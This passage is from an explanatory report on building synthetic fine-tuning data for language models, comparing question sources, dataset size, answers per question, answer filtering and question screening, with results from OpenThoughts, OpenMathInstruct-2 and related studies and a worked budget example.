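More than half of the requests from the 70B model ask for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and maths. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model retains some memory of the requests in its own fine-tuning data. If so, the seed dataset is in effect Meta's private training set, which nobody outside the company can inspect. The model's requests also leave gaps. Magpie's students were strong in chat but weak in maths, and adding 150,000 examples on maths, code and reasoning raised the GSM8K score of the 70B model's student from 47.9% to 63.1%. Xu and colleagues generated these examples with a system prompt that told the model which kind of user to expect, a method that requires the developer to choose the subjects again.

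### Comparing the methods with one teacher

Several of these comparisons changed who wrote the answers as well as the questions, but Guha and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 for every answer when they tested question sources. They grouped the sources by whether people wrote the questions, a model wrote or extracted them from existing text, or a model wrote them with little or no source material. No group was clearly best, and the leading science sources included both textbook questions extracted by a model and forum questions written by people. Individual sources differed much more than the groups did. A student trained on the worst science source scored 21.1%, about 8 points below the untrained student. How a developer obtains questions seems to matter less than which questions they are.

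They also tested whether mixing sources helped, keeping the total number of questions fixed. The student averaged 41.3% over the eight benchmarks with the two best programming sources and 36.4% with the best 16. One or two sources also worked best for maths and science. But each added source had done worse by itself than those already in the mix, and all the sources in a mix covered the same broad subject. The test therefore shows that variety doesn't make up for lower quality, but not that a student needs only one subject.

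The final OpenThoughts dataset combined 850,000 maths examples, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. A 7B student trained on it improved from 8.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2025, but fell from 12.7% to 10.2% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many disciplines. Scores this low are probably close to guessing, but there is no sign that the 1.2 million reasoning examples gave the student any of that knowledge.

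### The widest datasets of 2026

Some recent projects widen coverage by pooling earlier datasets. *Logics-STEM* (2026) draws questions from 23 sources, including NaturalReasoning, the OpenThoughts dataset and GSM8K, and sorts them into maths, other sciences, humanities and social science, business, medicine and biology, and code. Pooling does not fill gaps that all the sources share. It can also bring in test questions, since three of the 23 sources are TheoremQA, JEEBench and the main GPQA set, which contains GPQA Diamond. Unless the developers removed those questions, these benchmarks are not a fair test of a student model trained on the pool.

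*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a group of open models, turns existing questions into dialogues between a learner and a tutor. The questions come from MegaScience, a collection that ranges from physics and medicine to economics, and from the Open Reaction Database, a public record of chemical reactions. Qwen3.5-397B plays both the learner, who attempts each question, and the tutor, who gives hints and points out mistakes. The new model trains on the learner's side of the dialogue, which gives it practice in correcting its own work but does not widen the range of subjects.

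*SPARK* (2026) starts from research papers, sampled to balance the disciplines, and has the most even spread of sciences among these datasets. From 370,000 papers, its developers produced 234,000 questions with answers:

| Discipline | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Physics | 21.4% |
| Maths and computer science | 17.0% |
| Chemistry | 15.7% |
| Medicine and health | 11.1% |
| Life science | 9.4% |
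| Materials science and engineering | 8.6% |
| Earth and atmospheric science | 8.5% |
| Others, including energy (0.7%) | 8.5% |

Maths and computer science together make up 17% of the questions here, whereas maths alone makes up most of WebInstruct. The disciplines are still not evenly represented, partly because the pipeline accepted more questions in some than in others. The named disciplines are all scientific or technical, so a developer who also wants questions on law or social science would need another source, such as NaturalReasoning.

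## Is it better to add examples, add new questions or clean the answers?

A developer can spend a data budget on more examples, new questions, or checking the teacher's answers. More data usually helps, but each tenfold increase removes only a modest share of the remaining errors. New questions help far more than extra answers once each question has hundreds of answers, and about as much when each has only a few. With a strong teacher, checking the answers has helped little. Choosing better questions before the teacher answers them has helped much more, at least in maths and science.

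### What ten times the data buys

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, measured how test error falls as a synthetic dataset grows. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new questions modelled on GSM8K and MATH, with one answer to each. The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on larger and larger samples and fitted a power law. If D is the number of examples and E the share of test questions the student gets wrong, then

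$$E(D)\propto D^{-\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx 0.15 \text{ on GSM8K},\quad \alpha\approx 0.05 \text{ on MATH}$$

Ten times the data cuts the error by 29% on GSM8K (10^−0.15 = 0.71) and by 11% on MATH (10^−0.05 = 0.89). A student that solves 80% of GSM8K would reach about 86%, and one that solves half of MATH would reach about 55%. Halving the error would take about 100 times as much data on GSM8K and about a million times as much on MATH. Setlur and colleagues note that pre-training improves much faster with data than this.

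The exponents are only a rough guide, because other experiments give steeper curves. With the Xwin-Math data, Llama-2-7B's error on MATH fell from 92.1% with 7,500 synthetic examples to 59.4% with 480,000, an exponent of about 0.11. On GSM8K it fell from 50.5% to 17.4% with 960,000 examples, an exponent of about 0.22.

Toshniwal and colleagues trained an 8B student on 1 million, 2 million, 5 million and all 14 million examples of OpenMathInstruct-2. Its MATH score rose at every step, with no sign of levelling off. With 1 million examples, the student already beat NuminaMath-7B-CoT's 55.2%, and with all 14 million it reached 67.8%. Fourteen times the data therefore reduced its errors by at most 28%.

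Most of that growth came from extra answers. The smaller samples took one solution from each question in turn, so the million-example sample must have contained nearly all of the 607,000 distinct questions, with fewer than two answers per question on average. The full dataset has about 23 answers per question. Each student also made two passes through its data, so training length grew in proportion to sample size.

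The OpenThoughts data shows how unevenly benchmarks respond. Guha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100,000 of its examples and on the full 1.2 million:

| Benchmark | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.3 | 69.0 | 32% |
| AIME 2025 | 41.0 | 53.3 | 21% |
| AMC 2023 | 86.8 | 93.5 | 51% |
| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 51.0 | 53.7 | 6% |
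| LiveCodeBench | 43.7 | 64.5 | 37% |

The extra 1.1 million examples seem wasted if we look only at MATH-500, but the LiveCodeBench results are a reason to add more. Guha and colleagues also saw dips and jumps in their scaling curves that retraining and retesting did not fully explain, so comparing any two dataset sizes gives an imprecise measure of the effect of adding examples.

### A thousand examples or a million

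The well-known datasets s1K and LIMO are deliberately small, each with around 1,000 difficult questions and detailed reasoning from a strong model. According to *More Data or Better Data?* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025), s1K excludes questions that two existing models could already answer. From the rest, it includes questions in every branch of mathematics, with preference given to those with long reasoning. LIMO's questions were also selected for difficulty, diversity and depth of reasoning.

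Guha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, on s1.1 (s1K with DeepSeek-R1's answers) and on samples of their own data. They made more passes over small datasets, 13 for fewer than 1,000 examples and five for more than 3,160, which partly makes up for their shorter training. They report, in plots, that their own data did better at every scale.

Dataset size does not fully explain OpenThoughts' results. The same base model averaged 55.3% on 12 benchmarks after training on OpenThoughts, which has 1.2 million examples, and 42.1% after training on AM, an earlier reasoning dataset with 1.4 million.

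In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues trained two base models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen2.5-3B, on a mix of 20% examples from the dataset being tested and 80% from a fixed collection of maths and code. s1K and LIMO produced modest gains, which they attributed to the small number of examples. OpenR1-Math-220K, built on similar principles but with more than 220,000 examples, raised the MATH score by 8.96 points.

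The fixed 20% share puts small datasets at a disadvantage. If every training run was the same length, the student saw each s1K example about 220 times as often as each OpenR1 example. The result shows that 220,000 good examples are better than 1,000 repeated many times, but it doesn't show how many ordinary examples it takes to match 1,000 good ones.

A thousand examples may be enough for a student that is already strong. In the comparison of teachers on s1K, the student trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers scored 95.4% on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached only 90.0% after training on 1.2 million examples. The s1K student therefore almost certainly started from a better model and mainly had to learn to reason at length.

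### Distinct questions and repeated answers

A dataset can vary in its questions, the sources of those questions, and the answers to each one. Papers often call all three "diversity", but they have quite different effects.

Toshniwal and colleagues tested the effect of the number of distinct questions. Each dataset had 256,000 question-answer pairs, drawn from 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 6,500 MATH training questions, so the number of answers per question fell from about 256 to about 39 as questions were added. The student's score on held-out MATH problems rose steadily with the number of questions, and was 10.5 points higher with 6,500 than with 1,000.

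Guha and colleagues ran a similar test and found almost no effect. They kept the dataset at 31,600 examples and had DeepSeek-R1 answer each question once, four times or 16 times. Sixteen answers per question leave room for only 1,975 questions. The table gives the average over all eight benchmarks:

| Training questions | Repeated questions | 1 answer each | 4 answers each | 16 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
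| Code | kept | 39.8 | 41.2 | 41.3 |
| Maths | removed | 41.7 | 39.2 | 40.1 |
| Science | removed | 35.0 | 35.8 | 36.2 |

In OpenThoughts, training on 16 answers per question did slightly better than training on one for code and science. For maths, one answer did best, although the paper's main text lists four as the best. Most of these gaps are close to the noise. OpenThoughts used 16 answers for every subject because this produced a much larger dataset from the same questions. The 850,000 maths examples in its final dataset therefore cover only about 53,000 questions.

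The two results are compatible because going from one answer to 16 is very different from going from 39 to 256. A long reasoning trace also contains more to learn from than a short worked solution, and two traces for the same question can differ a lot.

The source of the extra answers also matters. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on answers from GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini, then had it generate up to four correct answers to each question. Training on these worked as well as doubling the number of questions with answers from the larger models. But when they kept the number of questions at 8,000 or 16,000 and increased the student's answers from 10,000 to 50,000 (only about six per question for the set of 8,000), the improvement stopped, and on GSM8K the error rose again.

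New questions can also be better than existing ones on the same topics. Zhao and colleagues collected more than 75,000 existing questions similar to MATH problems that their model had got wrong. Adding them lowered its MATH score by 1.7 points. They then had a language model write new questions resembling the collected ones, and kept those it answered the same way twice. The new questions raised the score by 3.7 points. If any of the problems the model originally got wrong were test problems, part of this gain would come from training on questions very similar to those in the test.

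### More sources

Adding sources is not the same as adding questions. A source with half a million questions can fill a dataset of 31,600 by itself, so drawing on 16 sources changes where the questions come from without increasing their number. Guha and colleagues took equal numbers of questions from the best 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 sources in each subject:

| Sources mixed | Code | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
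| 1 | 39.9 | 37.6 | 33.6 |
| 2 | 41.3 | 34.3 | 33.7 |
| 4 | 38.6 | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| 8 | 37.0 | 35.8 | 31.1 |
| 16 | 36.4 | 33.8 | 30.8 |

For code and science, the scores fall roughly as expected given the lower quality of each added source. The maths scores are harder to explain, because the second-best source scored 37.4 by itself, almost as much as the best, but the two together scored 34.3.

Some of these differences are due to chance. The best source in each subject was used for training twice, once in the ranking of sources and once as the one-source mix, and the two averages differ by 0.5 to 1.1 points. A drop of 3.3 points is larger than that, so mixing may sometimes do harm for reasons other than quality. The advantage of two code sources over 16, about 5 points, is clearly more than noise, but the advantage of two over one could be noise.

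### Repeated attempts at agent tasks

Agents gain more from a few sources than maths students do, probably because their benchmarks test different kinds of work. With 10,000 examples, Raoof and colleagues got an average of 16.7% from the single best source and 18.2% from the best four. They then tried the best 4, 8 and 16 sources with 100,000 examples and a 32B student. The last row of the table is for their final dataset, in which a model had rewritten the tasks from the Tezos forum:

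| 100,000 examples from | SWE-Bench Verified (100 tasks) | OT-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sources | 45.3 | 36.9 | 21.7 |
| 8 sources | 49.0 | 38.9 | 22.9 |
| 16 sources | 40.3 | 33.1 | 20.6 |
| 4 sources, with rewritten tasks | 55.7 | 41.3 | 26.2 |

Using sixteen sources gave worse results than using four on every benchmark. Using eight gave slightly better results than four, but the differences could be due to chance. The paper's introduction describes expanding the set of sources to increase diversity, but its results section reports keeping the original four.

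Rewriting tasks helped more, but only at the larger size. At 10,000 examples, none of six ways of rewriting, such as adding constraints or making the task harder, improved on the original average of 15.6%. The difference is probably due to how often the original tasks were repeated. The Tezos source had about 900 distinct task descriptions. If each of the four sources supplied a quarter of the data, each Tezos task appeared about three times in the set of 10,000, nine times in 31,600 and 28 times in 100,000. Results with the original tasks levelled off between 31,600 and 100,000 examples. Each rewritten description appeared only once or twice, even in the largest set.

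Rewriting may not account for all of the improvement, because in the same run Raoof and colleagues also gave more attempts to tasks on which a small model, GPT-5-nano, had written long responses. They did not test the two changes separately at this size.

Together, the experiments give a rough idea of when repetition stops paying:

| Experiment | Distinct questions | Answers per question | Effect of more answers |
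|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts, fixed size | 31,600 down to 1,975 | 1 to 16 | about the same |
| OpenMathInstruct-2, growing dataset | 607,000 | 2 to 23 | still improving |
| OpenMathInstruct-2, fixed size | 6,500 down to 1,000 | 39 to 256 | 10.5 points worse |
| OpenThoughts-Agent, growing dataset | about 900 Tezos tasks | 9 to 28 | no further gain |
| Setlur and colleagues, student's own answers | 8,000 | 1 to 6 | flat or worse |

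For maths with a strong teacher, up to about 20 answers per question seems safe, but by 256 the developer would have done much better with new questions. None of these experiments shows where between 23 and 256 new questions become the better choice. With agent tasks or a weak teacher, this happens with fewer answers per question.

### Wrong answers in the training set

Toshniwal and colleagues added wrong answers to the training data to measure the harm they do. In one version, they put back solutions that their filter had rejected for ending in the wrong answer. In the other, they paired correct solutions with unrelated questions. They made 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of the data wrong, in datasets of at least 64,000 examples.

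With 256,000 or more examples, 20% of either kind of wrong solution lowered the student's performance little or not at all. With shuffled solutions, the student still performed well at 40%. This is surprising, because the training loss treats right and wrong answers alike. The errors probably do little harm because they don't form a pattern. The correct solutions all use the same methods, while a strong teacher's mistakes differ from question to question. A shuffled solution also contains correct mathematics, although it answers a different question.

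Mistakes that form a pattern are more harmful, as an experiment by Setlur and colleagues shows. They collected steps that usually led their student model to a wrong answer and inserted them into solutions that still ended correctly, so a check of the final answer would have passed every solution. A student trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had written them and tended to produce more such steps itself.

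So a tolerance of 20% applies to scattered errors from a strong teacher in a large dataset. A student trained on its own solutions can tolerate fewer errors, because those solutions repeat the student's existing patterns.

### Filtering the answers

Removing scattered errors mostly did little to improve the student, as expected if training tolerates them. When Toshniwal and colleagues removed suspicious solutions from a set of 128,000 written by Llama-3.1-405B, the student scored between 43.0% and 43.8%, compared with 43.6% without filtering.

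Guha and colleagues made a fairer test by keeping the size constant. They generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and drew 31,600 from what remained. They compared each filter with a random half of the answers and with the full set:

| Training questions | All 63,200 | Random half | Majority vote | Check by a GPT model | Best filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 42.2 | 39.8 | 41.3 | 40.7 | 42.3 |
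| Maths | 41.9 | 41.6 | 41.0 | 40.0 | 41.1 |
| Science | 38.3 | 36.5 | 35.7 | 35.6 | 37.5 |

The two filters meant to select correct answers helped slightly with code but slightly hurt results in maths and science. The best filters used other criteria. For code, the best was a text classifier that favoured answers resembling DeepSeek-R1's answers to competition problems, and for science, it was a filter that favoured long answers. Even these did no better than keeping every answer, which avoids the filtering step but doubles the amount of training.

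Correctness filters may discard some of the most useful examples. They remove more answers to hard questions than to easy ones, as well as good answers that they cannot check. In an earlier OpenThoughts dataset, removing proof questions lowered a student's average score from 41.9% to 39.4%. On three programming benchmarks, a student trained on 16,000 examples that had passed tests written by a language model scored 1.3 to 3.1 points lower than one trained on 16,000 random examples.

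Larger students may benefit more from checked answers. With the same earlier dataset, verifying the answers raised a 32B student's average from 62.1% to 64.5% but lowered a 7B student's from 45.0% to 41.9%. This is only one comparison at each size, but it is a reason to test results from small students on large ones before applying them.

Cleaning reasoning traces can make the student much worse. Guha and colleagues took 12,000 traces and removed the passages where the teacher reconsidered, which they found by searching for phrases such as "wait". The student's average on four benchmarks fell from 51.4% to 26.3%. However, the average trace shrank from 11,593 tokens to 328, so the procedure removed almost all of the reasoning, not just the reconsideration. When they instead dropped every trace longer than 8,192 tokens, the student's average fell to 42.3%, partly because fewer examples remained.

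Agents also learned more from long attempts. Raoof and colleagues got an average of 19.9% by keeping only attempts with at least five turns, compared with 18.4% when they removed attempts that had run out of time. Filtering did help in this case, though it selected for length rather than correctness, and the advantage remained when they matched the number of training tokens.

### Choosing the questions

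Filtering questions helped much more. Guha and colleagues tried two main methods. One kept the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest. The other kept the questions that got the longest responses when a small GPT model answered them directly. The table compares both methods with choosing questions at random. The last column is the average score on benchmarks in the same subject as the training questions.

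| Training questions | Filter | All eight benchmarks | Same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | rated hardest | 43.0 | 27.7 |
| Code | longest responses | 42.2 | 26.6 |
| Code | random | 39.7 | 28.6 |
| Maths | rated hardest | 35.5 | 59.3 |
| Maths | longest responses | 41.9 | 66.0 |
| Maths | random | 35.2 | 56.6 |
| Science | rated hardest | 33.5 | 46.4 |
| Science | longest responses | 35.9 | 50.9 |
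| Science | random | 33.8 | 44.6 |

For maths and science, response length worked far better than a difficulty rating. In maths, it raised the score on maths benchmarks by 9.4 points. For code, the difficulty rating gave the best overall average, but the gain came from maths and science benchmarks, and the programming score fell slightly. The finding that harder questions make better training data therefore holds for the overall averages, but it does not mean that hard programming questions improved the student's programming.

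The method can also fail badly. The maths responses in the table came from GPT-4.1-mini. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, the student's average fell to 6.8%. GPT-4o-mini may have written its longest responses to broken or endless questions. A developer should read a sample of the selected questions before paying for answers to them.

A similar filter worked for agents. Training on the tasks where GPT-5 wrote the longest responses gave an average score of 17.4%, compared with 14.1% for random tasks. But the tasks with the shortest responses also beat random ones, at 16.0%, which would be odd if length measured only difficulty. Part of the gain may be luck, or GPT-5 may have written medium-length responses to vague tasks.

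Zhao and colleagues sorted training examples by the length of their reasoning and found no clear relation between difficulty and results. They grouped finished traces, while Guha and colleagues used short direct responses to choose questions, so the results don't contradict each other. Length is also only a rough sign of difficulty.

How hard the questions should be probably depends on the size of the dataset. Dang and colleagues cite Sorscher and others (2022), who found that easy examples are better when data is scarce because they teach the broad pattern. They also found that easy examples become redundant when data is plentiful, so harder ones are better.

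### Using wrong answers instead of discarding them

Supervised fine-tuning can only train a model to imitate answers, but other methods let it learn from mistakes. Setlur and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make one of two texts more probable relative to the other. Pairing whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning. This pairing penalises every step of the wrong solution, including the correct steps.

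Locating the mistake worked better. In one GSM8K problem, Betty has half the price of a $100 wallet. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice that, so she needs another $5. Suppose the student first writes that she has $50, and 90% of its attempts to continue from there succeed. It then writes that her parents and grandparents give her $30 in total, instead of $45, and only 10% of continuations succeed. The method finds the first step with the lowest success rate, cuts the solution off there, and trains the student to prefer a correct solution over the truncated one.

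This worked as well as fine-tuning on eight times as many synthetic questions. The extra samples come from the student, which is a small model, rather than from an expensive teacher. But the method requires known or trusted answers and a separate training stage.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The results can be combined in an example. Suppose a developer wants to improve a 7B student at maths, has a large pool of candidate questions, and can pay for 1 billion generated tokens. The calculation assumes that:

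- a reasoning trace takes 10,000 tokens for an average question and 12,000 for a hard one;
- a short response for screening takes 500 tokens, at the same price per token;
- the teacher is strong enough that fewer than 20% of its answers are wrong;
- the power-law exponents of 0.05 to 0.15 apply to long traces as well as short solutions.

With no screening, the developer gets 100,000 traces, one for each of 100,000 random questions. The alternative is to spend a tenth of the budget on screening:

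| Step | Tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Screen 200,000 questions by response length | 100 million | 18,750 questions kept |
| Write four traces for each | 900 million | 75,000 examples |
| Check the answers | none | all 75,000 kept |

Under the power laws, training on 75,000 examples instead of 100,000 should raise the error by 1.4% to 4.4%. In the OpenThoughts experiment, screening by response length cut the error on maths benchmarks from 43.4% to 34.0%, a drop of about 22%. If that carries over, a student trained on the 75,000 screened examples would make 18% to 21% fewer errors than one trained on 100,000 unscreened examples. Under the same power laws, cutting the error by 22% through size alone would take between 5 and 130 times as many examples.

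Four traces per question is well within the range where repetition did little harm. The developer could instead keep 75,000 questions and answer each once, but the screening would be much less strict, since it would have to accept more than a third of the candidates. With a pool of a million questions, one answer each would be reasonable.

Checking the answers would not be worthwhile here. If a check discarded 20% of the traces, the smaller dataset would raise the error by another 1.1% to 3.4%, and correctness filters brought no gain in maths to offset this. Toshniwal and colleagues found a tolerance of 20% in datasets larger than this one of 75,000, but the OpenThoughts filters brought no gain in maths even with only 31,600 examples. If the teacher got half its answers wrong, however, the developer should check them.

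The best way to divide the budget changes if the answers are short. Four worked solutions of 240 tokens take 960 tokens, while screening ten candidates to find one good question takes 5,000. Unless a much cheaper model can do the screening, the money is better spent on new questions, with perhaps 10 or 20 answers to each.
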